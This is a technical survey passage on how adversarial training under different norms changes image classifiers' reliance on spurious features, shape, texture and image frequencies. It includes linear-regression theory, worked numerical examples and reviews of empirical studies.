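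For a cue that covers many pixels, the total change across them matters. Suppose pictures of lakes are brighter than pictures of forests by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.03 can change a picture's average brightness by at most 0.03. An ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 1 has to spread that budget over 150,528 values, so it can change the average by less than 0.003. Neither can make a typical lake picture as dark as a typical forest picture, so brightness remains useful to a classifier under either attack.

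### The cost of an attack on a linear model

The account so far predicts which cues survive, but not whether a model will put more weight on the survivors than it did before. Moayeri and colleagues answered this for linear regression, where the model predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of features. In their set-up the features X follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\rangle + W,$$

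where W is normal noise with variance σ_w². The true weights θ^opt are non-zero only for core features, so a model trained without an adversary, on unlimited data, gives the spurious features zero weight.

The adversary may add any δ of size at most ε to the features, and the model θ minimises the expected squared error under the worst δ. To remove this inner search, we need the dual norm of the weights:

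$$\|\theta\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$$

The dual norm of the weights is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the model's output. An ℓ∞ adversary can move every feature by the full amount, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ1 adversary does best by putting the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is that absolute weight. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

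Write r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ for the model's error without an attack. The derivation then takes three steps.

1. The attack changes the output by at most ε‖θ‖\_\*, in whichever direction makes the error worse. The worst error is therefore |r| + ε‖θ‖\_\*, and the adversary can always reach it.
2. Squaring and averaging gives 𝔼[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖\_\* 𝔼|r| + ε²‖θ‖\_\*².
3. Since r is normal with mean zero, its average size is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation σ_θ.

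The result is equivalent to Theorem 1 of Moayeri and colleagues:

$$L(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\,\|\theta\|_* + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2, \qquad \sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}) + \sigma_w^2$$

Adversarial training thus trades fit, measured by σ_θ, against the dual norm of the weights, so it can favor weights that fit slightly worse if their dual norm is smaller. L is also provably convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum.

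Statisticians have long used penalties of this kind. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) showed in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that ℓ2 adversarial training behaves much like ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights. Training against ℓ∞ attacks behaves like the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. On medical data from 442 diabetes patients, the lasso and ℓ∞ training produced almost indistinguishable weights. Ribeiro and colleagues extended the dual form to classification, where the attack reduces the score for the correct label by ε‖θ‖\_\*.

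A deep network has no single set of weights on its pixels, but when the perturbation budget ε is small, the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels plays a similar role. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, approximate the network's adversarial loss by its ordinary loss plus ε times the norm of this gradient, which in a linear model is proportional to the weights.

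### Why the norm matters

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect of the norm as a game between model and adversary. If the model uses only core features, an ℓ2 or ℓ1 adversary uses its entire budget to perturb them and leaves the spurious features clean. The spurious features then become useful because they correlate with the core ones, even though they were redundant before. If the model relied only on spurious features, the core ones would be clean and even more useful. At equilibrium the model uses both, and the share of its reliance that falls on spurious features grows with the adversary's budget.

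An ℓ∞ adversary perturbs every feature at once, so the model has no unperturbed feature to rely on. It can still reduce the effect of the perturbation by relying on a spurious feature that varies over a wider range than the core features. A perturbation of size ε distorts such a feature proportionally less, and the model needs only a small weight on it to produce the same change in its output.

These effects occur only when the features are correlated. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, solved the ℓ2 case for independent features. In that case, the best weights under attack are the true weights multiplied by a common factor below 1, so a zero weight stays zero.

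Ilyas and colleagues found a related effect in a classification model with two normally distributed classes. As the ℓ2 budget grows, the learned covariance matrix moves towards a multiple of the identity, which is the covariance of uncorrelated features with equal variance. A classifier with that covariance treats a spurious feature as independent evidence, even when it only duplicates a core feature.

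### A worked example

Suppose a classifier uses one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The label is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The perturbation budget is ε = 0.5, half a standard deviation of either feature. Without an adversary, the best weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one, written (1, 0).

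If the model can use only the core feature, the best weight under attack is about 0.93. The error variance is then 0.07² + 0.1² = 0.0149. With a single weight, all three dual norms are 0.93, and the formula gives a loss of about 0.322.

Now move some weight across, to (0.75, 0.25). The error variance becomes

$$0.25^2 + 0.25^2 - 2(0.9)(0.25)(0.25) + 0.1^2 = 0.0225,$$

so the fit is worse. Under ℓ2, however, the dual norm falls from 0.93 to √0.625 ≈ 0.79, and the cost is

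$$0.0225 + 2(0.798)(0.5)(0.15)(0.791) + 0.25(0.625) \approx 0.273.$$

Using a feature that has no effect on the label has made the model easier to defend. The table repeats the calculation for the other norms and adds the weights that make the model easiest to defend under each one. In the last row, the spurious feature has three times the range and a third of the weight in the trial pair (0.083), which keeps its contribution to the prediction the same.

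| Adversary | Dual norm of the trial weights | Cost of the trial weights | Best weights (core, spurious) | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.79 | 0.273 | (0.69, 0.25) | 0.264 |
| ℓ1 | 0.75 | 0.253 | (0.47, 0.47) | 0.213 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.00 | 0.392 | (0.93, 0) | 0.322 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature scaled up threefold | 0.83 | 0.296 | (0.60, 0.11) | 0.282 |

Under ℓ1, the model splits its weight equally between the two features, because only the largest weight counts and an equal split keeps it as low as possible. Under ℓ∞ at equal scale, the model puts no weight on the spurious feature, because moving weight there would worsen the fit and leave the sum of the weights unchanged. In general, with two features, the spurious one gets some weight when its scale relative to the core feature's, multiplied by the correlation, exceeds 1. The correlation in this example is 0.9, so the spurious feature's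 scale only has to exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the core feature's, and a threefold difference is far more than that.

If the two correlated features become independent at test time, the core-only model's squared error stays at 0.0149. The (0.75, 0.25) model's error rises from 0.0225 to 0.135, and the best ℓ1 model's error rises from 0.064 to about 0.51.

### Moayeri and colleagues' simulations

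Moayeri and colleagues ran the same calculation with two core features, three spurious features and noise of 0.1. They measured reliance as the share of the squared weights on spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, this share rose with the attack budget. Under ℓ1, it levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious, because the weights became equal. Under ℓ∞, it rose only after they scaled up the spurious features, and then it grew with both the scale and the budget.

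Their measure understates reliance on a scaled-up feature, whose weight is small only because its values are large. In the last row of the table above, the spurious feature has 3% of the squared weight. When both features are rescaled to have the same variation, its share is 23%.

They then broke the correlations by adding random noise to the relation between the spurious features and the other features. They compared a model trained adversarially on all features with one trained adversarially on only the core features. Before the change, either model could have the lower loss, depending on the settings, but the model that used all the features was always more vulnerable to the change.

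Ridge regression can produce this kind of reliance without an adversary. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied nearly the same model with a ridge penalty and no attack. They replaced the core feature with an unrelated one, as if swapping a boat in front of the sea for a truck, and measured how strongly the model's output still correlated with the original label. This correlation is zero on average without the penalty but generally nonzero with it. They also proved that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning the penalty on data like the training set therefore produces some of that reliance.

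This fits the Waterbirds result described earlier, in which a strong penalty on large weights made a standard network rely more on the background. It also suggests that ℓ2 adversarial training affects shortcuts partly through the ordinary effect of shrinking weights. Comparisons between adversarially trained and standard models should at least use the same weight penalty for both.

### When ℓ∞ perturbations lower reliance

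In the model of Moayeri and colleagues, reliance on spurious features starts at zero, so it can only increase. But some of the ℓ∞-trained image networks they tested seemed to rely on backgrounds less than standard networks did, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this.

Wang and colleagues start from a classifier that already uses the shortcut. Each example has a core attribute, which always equals the label, and a spurious attribute, which matches it with probability ζ. The classifier sees only noisy measurements of both. For each value of an attribute, the measurements form a normal cluster, with mean μ or −μ and covariance Σ. The further apart the two clusters are relative to their spread, the easier the attribute is to read. They call this separability and define it as

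$$m = \mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

with m₁ for the core feature and m₂ for the spurious one. Because the core measurement is noisy, the spurious one carries extra evidence whenever ζ is above one half, and the best linear classifier on the training data gives it some weight.

Ordinary adversarial training recomputes the attack at every step, which makes it hard to analyse. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage proxy. They fit a classifier to clean data, shift every training point once in the direction that most increases this classifier's loss, and fit a second classifier to the shifted points. Then they compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious attribute does not help predict the label.

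The equations were solved for a very small ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.01 and the matching ℓ2 budget, with unit covariance and means between 0.5 and 3.

- With a moderate correlation between attribute and label, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data across a broad range of separabilities.
- With a severe correlation, ℓ∞ perturbations still helped where the core feature was the easier one to read. Where the spurious feature was easier, both kinds of perturbation did harm.
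- Perturbations under ℓ2 brought no consistent improvement anywhere.

Experiments on artificial two-dimensional data gave the same pattern, both with the proxy and with perturbations recomputed at every step.

Their formula for the second classifier shows why. With one measurement per attribute and unit variance, an ℓ∞ attack shifts both measurements by the same amount, which reduces both weights equally. The smaller weight loses a larger share of its value, so a classifier that relied mainly on the core feature now relies on it even more. An ℓ2 attack shifts each measurement in proportion to its weight, which leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged.

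Both attacks also move training points closer to the decision boundary, which favours the spurious feature. The two attributes agree on many of these points, which were safely classified before and had little influence on the fit. The attacks increase their influence, and so the benefit of using the shortcut. Under ℓ2 nothing offsets this, whereas under ℓ∞ the result depends on whether this effect is larger than the opposing one.

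How much does this matter? Maximising the accuracy formula directly for two cases, with a larger ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, gives an idea.

| Case | Spurious weight relative to core, clean | After ℓ∞ | After ℓ2 | Balanced accuracy, clean to ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.70, both means 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 92.8% to 92.9% |
| ζ = 0.95, core mean 1, spurious mean 2 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 63.0% to 57.9% |

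In the moderate case, the classifier barely relied on the shortcut to begin with, so there was little to gain. In the severe case, which is closer to a dataset like Waterbirds, the same budget led to a loss of five points. Two cases can't establish the size of the effect in general, but they are a reason not to infer a large benefit from the claim that ℓ∞ training lowers reliance.

### The assumption that separates the two results

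The two results don't differ because one concerns regression and the other classification. The formula of Moayeri and colleagues holds for any true weights, including a nonzero weight on the spurious feature. Suppose the best weights without an adversary are 0.8 on the core feature and 0.2 on the spurious one, perhaps because the core feature is a blurred bird and the background helps a little. With the worked example's correlation of 0.9, noise of 0.1 and budget of 0.5, the best weights become about (0.76, 0.16) under ℓ∞ and about (0.62, 0.33) under ℓ2. The ratio of spurious to core weight falls from 0.25 to 0.21 under ℓ∞ and rises to 0.53 under ℓ2.

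So the two theories agree if they make the same assumption about whether the standard model already uses the shortcut. Standard image networks usually do, and the one on Waterbirds used the background. Wang and colleagues therefore start from the more realistic assumption, though Moayeri and colleagues explain more generally why the norm matters.

For a linear model with features on the same scale, training against ℓ∞ attacks tends to strengthen whichever correlated cue is already dominant and weaken the rest. This reduces reliance on shortcuts if the dominant cue is a core feature. If the dominant cue is a shortcut, the model relies less on both core features and weaker shortcuts, which can look like progress on any test that includes only the weaker shortcuts. Training against ℓ2 attacks spreads weight more evenly over correlated cues, and training against ℓ1 attacks does so even more,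 which increases reliance on shortcuts that the standard model barely used.

Scale complicates this for photographs, because backgrounds and bright hospital tokens change pixel values far more than faint cues do. Under the linear theory, even ℓ∞ training should therefore favour backgrounds and tokens over both faint shortcuts and faint core features, such as the texture of lung tissue.

### How far the theory reaches

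Both theories assume linear models. A deep network learns its own features, and adversarial training can change these as well as the weights on them. Xin and colleagues' gradient approximation extends the penalty to deep networks only for small perturbation budgets, and it doesn't predict which features a network will learn.

Moayeri and colleagues also assume that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This assumption fits a bird pasted onto a background, but not a shortcut such as the object's colour, which occupies the same pixels as the core features. They analyse the expected loss, as if training data were unlimited. Real training sets are finite, and very few Waterbirds images show a waterbird on land.

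Wang and colleagues' results depend on the two-stage proxy. They checked it against ordinary adversarial training only on two-dimensional artificial data, and they leave a full theory of the multi-step version to future work. Their main perturbation budget, a hundredth of a standard deviation, is also far smaller than those that clearly increase reliance on shortcuts in Moayeri and colleagues' simulations.

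The theory is hard to apply in practice mainly because nobody has a good way to measure separability in real photographs, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so one cannot tell beforehand which side of the line a dataset falls on. The theory still makes directional predictions that an experiment can refute. Reliance on large, visible shortcuts should rise more under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞ training, and the rise should grow with the budget. Reliance on faint shortcuts should fall under ℓ∞ training, provided the model has a stronger cue to use instead.

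## Texture, shape and image frequency after adversarial training

According to the linear theory, adversarial training should suppress faint cues and leave strong ones intact. Surface texture in photographs is mostly faint because it consists of small brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, whereas an object's outline often divides large areas of different colour. A network trained against small perturbations should therefore rely less on texture and more on shape. On cue-conflict images, the best-known test, adversarially trained networks shift strongly towards shape. Tests that show a network one cue at a time give weaker and less consistent results.

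### Shape answers on cue-conflict images

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They downloaded the standard versions and trained the others on ImageNet with seven-step PGD under an ℓ2 budget of 3. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 57.9% for ResNet-50 and from 69.8% to 43.6% for GoogLeNet.

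Each network then labelled 1,200 cue-conflict images, which cover 16 broad classes such as cat, elephant and clock. Chen and colleagues converted the probabilities for ImageNet's 1,000 classes into probabilities for these 16. They excluded images where the answer matched neither the shape nor the texture, and calculated the share of the remaining answers that matched the shape. This share averaged about 25% for the three standard networks and about 67% for the adversarially trained ones. For ResNet-50, it rose from 22.2% to 70.4%.

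The share of shape answers rose both because shape answers increased and because texture answers decreased. Between 669 and 877 images remained for each network. Even with the least favourable counts in that range, ResNet-50 gave about 2.4 times as many shape answers after adversarial training and at most half as many texture answers.

### Removing one cue at a time

Chen and colleagues also removed shape or texture from ordinary ImageNet pictures. They used only pictures that both the standard and adversarially trained versions of a network labelled correctly (27,343 for ResNet-50), so both versions started from 100% accuracy. To remove shape, they cut each picture into a grid of 4, 16 or 64 patches and shuffled them. To remove texture, they replaced it with a random painting style, reduced the picture to pure black and white, or turned the object into a filled silhouette. The table gives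 accuracy in percent before and after adversarial training.

| Test images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | 34.6 → 16.9 | 49.7 → 31.2 | 58.0 → 34.5 |
| Random style | 6.3 → 9.1 | 13.7 → 12.5 | 10.7 → 15.6 |
| Black and white | 20.1 → 35.3 | 43.5 → 44.6 | 17.0 → 53.9 |
| Silhouettes | 7.7 → 9.3 | 10.2 → 24.1 | 4.0 → 22.3 |

Since intact accuracy is 100%, the share of accuracy lost equals the reliance R defined earlier. For ResNet-50, adversarial training raised reliance on the arrangement of the parts from 0.42 to 0.66, and reduced the loss from replacing an object with its silhouette from 0.96 to 0.78. The adversarially trained network therefore recognises 22% of silhouettes, compared with 4% for the standard one, but still fails on most of them.

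The choice of pictures makes the comparison slightly unequal. The 27,343 pictures are about 94% of those the adversarially trained ResNet-50 labels correctly, but only about 72% of those the standard one does, so they are probably among the easier ones for the standard network. That may explain part of the standard network's advantage on shuffled patches, but it can't explain why that network does worse on silhouettes.

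Gains on texture-free pictures also vary a lot between architectures. AlexNet gained 1.6 points on silhouettes and GoogLeNet lost a point on random styles, although both shifted to shape on cue-conflict images about as strongly as ResNet-50 did.

### Simpler detectors inside the network

Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection to see what had changed inside the networks. This method compares the parts of a picture where a hidden unit is active with regions that people have labelled with about 1,400 concepts, and assigns the unit the concept it matches best. After adversarial training, GoogLeNet had 102% more units for colours and 34% more for textures, but 20% fewer for objects and 26% fewer for parts of objects. AlexNet lost 30 dog units and 13 cat units, and gained 40 sky units and 12 ceiling units. Its units also responded to fewer concepts each, about 22 on average compared with 26.

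The networks that prefer shape also have more texture units. To see what these units do, Chen and colleagues switched off AlexNet's units one at a time and counted how many shape and texture answers changed on the cue-conflict images. In the standard network, switching off a texture unit changed nearly twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the adversarially trained network, it changed about the same number of each. A unit that Network Dissection labels "striped" may respond to any set of parallel edges, including those of an outline.

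The extra sky and ceiling units are more suggestive, because sky and ceilings are usually background. But counting units shows what a network's features encode, which is a poor guide to what the network uses to classify images.

### Other norms, budgets and transformers

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, ran a much wider comparison on publicly available networks. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-50 at nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They also tested XCiT, a family of vision transformers, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The test images, which people had also labelled in the laboratory, covered 17 kinds of change.

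Cue-conflict scores rose steadily with the budget under both norms. The table gives percent accuracy for ResNet-50 and the smallest XCiT, which has about as many parameters. High-pass images keep only fine detail, and low-pass images keep only coarse structure.

| Test images | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, ℓ2 (ε = 3) | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ (ε = 4/255) | XCiT, standard | XCiT, ℓ∞ (ε = 4/255) | People |
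|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 17.4 | 44.0 | 43.1 | 25.6 | 46.8 | 77.6 |
| Silhouettes | 48.1 | 60.6 | 58.8 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 75.3 |
| Edge drawings | 23.8 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 31.9 | 87.1 |
| Sketches | 61.3 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 91.6 |
| Random style | 34.4 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 |
| Reduced contrast | 83.6 | 32.1 | 29.3 | 98.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 |
| High-pass | 33.7 | 26.2 | 30.7 | 69.8 | 37.0 | 46.4 |
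| Low-pass | 39.0 | 40.3 | 38.5 | 46.7 | 39.8 | 56.1 |

The 44% for ResNet-50 here and the 70% that Chen and colleagues reported do not conflict, because the two papers score the test differently. Gavrikov and colleagues count shape answers as a share of all images, while Chen and colleagues count them as a share of the images the network labelled by either shape or texture. A network that gave 44 shape answers, 19 texture answers and 37 other answers on a hundred images would score 44% on the first measure and 70% on the second. Published "shape bias" figures are therefore comparable only when the papers used the same measure.

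The XCiT transformer's cue-conflict score rose from 25.6% to 46.8%. Yet on images that contain shape without the usual texture, it hardly improved or got worse. It gained two points on silhouettes, or about three images in this small set, stayed level on sketches, and lost about six points on edge drawings and nine on random styles. If adversarial training had made XCiT better at recognising shapes, at least some of these scores should have risen clearly. A simpler explanation is that the texture in cue-conflict images stopped interfering with shape recognition. The ResNet-50 results give more support for improved shape recognition, since it gained on both silhouettes and random styles, but it did not improve on sketches and barely improved on edge drawings.

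### The frequency explanation

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies represent gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies represent changes over a few pixels, such as fur or grain. Textures lie mostly in the middle and high frequencies, while shapes depend on the low ones.

Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that this explains the cue-conflict results. A standard network uses high-frequency detail, so a small change to that detail can fool it. Adversarial training penalises this, and the network becomes less sensitive to fine detail and relies more on coarse structure. The mathematics of the ℓ2 norm supports the claim that small high-frequency changes can fool a standard network. Splitting an image into frequencies preserves its Euclidean length, so a given perturbation budget allows the same size of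 change in any frequency band. Natural images vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones, so a change large enough to reverse many high-frequency cues would hardly affect low-frequency cues. This is the same effect of scale as in the linear theory.

Several measurements agree with this account:

- In the adversarially trained AlexNet, Chen and colleagues found smoother filters in the first layer. Adding random noise to a picture barely changed how noisy that layer's output was, whereas in the standard network much of the noise passed through.
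- Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, gave networks images with a growing share of their frequency components restored. A standard network kept improving as the fine detail returned, while an adversarially trained one soon levelled off.
- Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared 55 ImageNet models and found that the adversarially trained ones relied on lower frequencies.

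The low-pass row in the table fits less well with the idea that ResNet-50 stopped using fine detail. If it had, removing that detail should lower its score much less than before, yet its low-pass score hardly changed. Chen and colleagues' results for blurred pictures are also mixed. On their matched pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 26.8% to 29.3% under Gaussian blur and fell from 52.4% to 37.4% under defocus blur. One possible reason is that the strongest filters leave too little for either network to use, which would lower both averages. Gavrikov and colleagues also say that their account doesn't explain why random styles became easier for convolutional networks and harder for transformers.

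### When a band of frequencies is a shortcut

A shift from high to low frequencies reduces shortcut use only if the high-frequency cues were the shortcuts. Any frequency band can carry both core and spurious features. For example, compression noise from one hospital's scanner is a high-frequency shortcut. In a photo of a gull, the large blue background is a low-frequency shortcut, and the barring on the feathers is a high-frequency core feature.

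*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) proposes a way to detect such rules. For each class, the method ranks frequencies by how much they matter to a network, then filters the test images to keep only the top 1% or 10%. This removes most of what a person would use to recognise the object. If the network still recognises most images of the class from 1% of the frequencies, it has probably learned little about the object. If it also assigns many filtered images of other classes to this one, it is responding to the frequencies themselves, whatever the picture shows.

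The paper applied this test to networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. With only 10% of the frequencies kept, most of the networks showed a frequency shortcut for "container ship". A ResNet-18 trained with randomly styled images, a method meant to reduce reliance on texture, still had shortcuts for "Siamese cat", "ox" and "golden retriever". Training that discourages reliance on texture can therefore leave frequency shortcuts in place. The same test would work on adversarially trained networks and would distinguish a network that has learned the outline of a ship from one that has learned the typical spacing of coarse stripes.

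### Decisions that rest on a few pixels

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the linear theory predicts sparse weights, because training then behaves like the lasso. Deep networks show something similar. Duan and colleagues reported in 2023 that ℓ∞ adversarial training concentrates a network's decision on a small number of pixels, and called this the inequality phenomenon. They measured it on attribution maps, which give each pixel a value for its influence on the prediction. With the n values sorted from the smallest, φ₁, to the largest, φₙ, the Gini value of a map is

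$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{2\,(\phi_1 + 2\phi_2 + \dots + n\phi_n)}{n\,(\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n)} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Four pixels with equal influence give a value of 0. If one of the four has all the influence, the value is 0.75, and it approaches 1 for a large image with a single influential pixel.

In *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2023) measured a Gini value of 0.54 for a standard ResNet-18 on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and 0.93 after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images, the value rose only from 0.53 to 0.67.

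Concentration can make a network more vulnerable to changes in its most influential pixels. On the ImageNet images, random noise on these pixels, or patches covering them, caused more errors in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one. The result reversed for patches on CIFAR-100, where black patches produced an error rate of 56% in the standard network and 40% in the adversarially trained one, so this weakness is not a general consequence of adversarial training.

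Chen, Dong and Xie added a second term to the training loss to undo this concentration of influence. The term encourages the network's gradient with respect to the pixels to point in the same direction as that of a fixed standard network, without constraining its size. At the highest setting, the Gini value fell from 0.93 to 0.69, while accuracy under attack dropped only from 33.3% to 31.2%. The error rate fell from about 70% to about 10% under targeted noise, and from 40.8% to 24.2% under targeted patches. But when they added up influence over blocks of pixels, the inequality barely changed (0.565 to 0.532), because influence had spread out only within the same few regions.

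The location of those regions matters for shortcuts. A decision concentrated on a bird's bill is safer than one spread over the lake, but a Gini value does not measure location. Chen, Dong and Xie published example maps in which influence lay mostly on parts of the object, such as wings, but they did not test whether that held for shortcuts with known locations. Copying the gradient directions of a standard network could also bring back some of that network's shortcuts.

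Cutout, an older remedy they tested, trains a network on images with squares masked out. Combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-100, it cut errors under black patches from 40.5% to 12.6%, but errors under white patches stayed at about 41%. The network had learned to cope with black squares, but not with missing information in general.

### Excessive invariance

Excessive invariance is the opposite of the failure seen in adversarial examples: the image's true class changes, but the network's prediction stays the same. Adversarial training can cause this directly, because it trains the network to give the same label to every image within the perturbation budget of a training image. If some of those images belong to another class, the network learns to ignore the differences that separate the two classes.

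Whether the set includes them depends on the images. A handwritten digit in a common dataset has 28 by 28 grey pixels, and an ℓ2 budget of 3 is enough to turn nine black pixels white (√9 = 3). That can close the gap at the top of a 4 and make it a 9. In a colour photograph, where each pixel has three values, the same budget turns only three black pixels white, which rarely alters what the picture shows. In photographs, the danger is mainly with classes that differ in faint detail spread over many pixels, such as two kinds of farmland seen from the air or healthy and diseased tissue. Texture is the core feature for these classes, and a network that has learned to ignore it may rely on a bold spurious feature instead.

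The collapse on reduced contrast looks like a related failure. In tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, ResNet-50 fell from 83.6% to about 30%. On the matched pictures of Chen and colleagues, it fell from 61.5% to 3.4% under low contrast and from 64.5% to 3.7% in artificial fog. If the contrast of two pictures is shrunk to 3% around the same mid-grey, no pixel value can differ between them by more than about 7.7 steps out of 255, so an image halfway between them is within 4 steps of both. A network that kept its label constant within an ℓ∞ budget of 4 would have to give both pictures the same label, whatever they showed. Training enforces this constancy only around images of normal contrast, so the argument is a reason to expect a tendency, not a proof. Gavrikov and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the unusual low-frequency content of such images, and both explanations may be right.

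### What a preference for shape measures

Critics of the cue-conflict test question whether its score reflects the use of shape at all. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer, which is used to make the images, carries over colour and fragments of outline along with texture. It also covers the background, so the images contain more texture than shape for a network to use. People in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. These objections weaken the claim that standard networks prefer texture while people prefer shape. They matter less when comparing two networks on the same images, because the same flaws affect both.

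Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape share is only a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A rising share in this comparison may therefore mean only that texture recognition has deteriorated faster than shape recognition.

They found a clear case of this with quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with less precision to save memory. As they reduced several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy fell and the networks became worse at recognising both shapes and textures, but the shape share on cue-conflict images rose. Quantisation doesn't teach a network to recognise shapes, so damage alone can raise the shape share.

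Kim and colleagues built a test that presents each cue by itself. The shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black, and the texture images show shuffled patches from the object's interior. The classes are ones that people easily recognise from that cue, such as hourglass for shape and strawberry for texture. The network ranks all its labels for each image, and its score is the average of 1 divided by the correct label's rank, so an image scores 1 if the correct label is first and 0.5 if it is second. They tested twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s, eight of which are in the table.

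| Training | Score on contours | Score on texture patches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.564 | 0.569 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.550 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | 0.509 | 0.550 |
| ℓ2, ε = 1 | 0.538 | 0.542 |
| ℓ2, ε = 3 | 0.496 | 0.501 |
| ℓ2, ε = 5 | 0.432 | 0.506 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.5/255 | 0.607 | 0.539 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 0.501 | 0.514 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 0.531 | 0.504 |

Only the two networks with the smallest budget in each norm, out of twelve, recognised contours clearly better than the standard one. At the ℓ2 budget of 3 that Chen and colleagues used, both scores fell by about 12%. The same network's shape share on cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 69%. Larger budgets raise the cue-conflict score and, if anything, lower the contour score.

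This is good evidence against reading the shape share as a measure of shape recognition, but it doesn't establish that adversarially trained networks use shape less. Thin white lines on black are high-frequency patterns, which these networks handle badly. ResNet-50 improved on silhouettes, which are large filled areas, in both of the earlier studies. Adversarial training may well strengthen one kind of shape use, the use of broad outlines, while weakening another, the use of fine contours.

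The contour scores are also noisier than they look. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered the score by 0.16, more than the difference between the standard network and the one trained at the largest budget. Such a small change in budget is unlikely to have that effect, but random variation between training runs could. The published confidence intervals are far too narrow to include this variation, so the two rises at the smallest budgets may be due to chance.

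Kim and colleagues' validation of their test is also somewhat circular. They assumed beforehand that adversarial training should not change the preference between shape and texture, and counted it in their test's favour when it found no significant change. They ran three other tests on the same networks. A test that fills silhouettes with textures agreed with theirs, but cue conflict and a test based on Burgert and colleagues' suppression method both found a significant change. Their assumption cannot settle which tests are right, because it presupposes the answer. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, a 2025 paper covering convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models, scores networks on images with some of the cues removed and also reports close agreement with the cue-conflict measure.

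### Suppression tests and matched damage

Suppression tests avoid the forced choice between shape and texture. But comparing how much performance drops when each is suppressed requires the two manipulations to be equally strong. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that the manipulations in Burgert and colleagues' study were not equally strong.

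Their remedy is a common scale of damage. They describe every image with fixed, hand-designed features and compute J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a manipulation is then

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

On the damage scale, a value of 0 means that the classes remain as separable as before. They blurred images to remove texture and warped them to disrupt shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, so they concluded that the networks rely more on texture, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had found. This result is unlikely to settle the question, because the scale depends on the hand-designed features and blurring removes more than texture.

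The dispute is less serious for adversarial training. If a tester evaluates a standard and an adversarially trained network on the same blurred images, the difference in loss needs no calibration across cues. Calibration is needed only to claim that a network relies on shape more than on texture.

The studies discussed here provide little evidence on how adversarial training affects newer models. Jiang, Luo and colleagues tested five convolutional networks and five transformers, none of them adversarially trained. Burgert and colleagues' main comparison included CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Its image encoder came closest to people in its use of cues, but it was not adversarially trained either. The adversarially trained networks in Kim and colleagues' study were all ResNet-50s. The only evidence here on adversarially trained transformers is therefore the XCiT results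 from 2023, and there is none on adversarially trained CLIP encoders.

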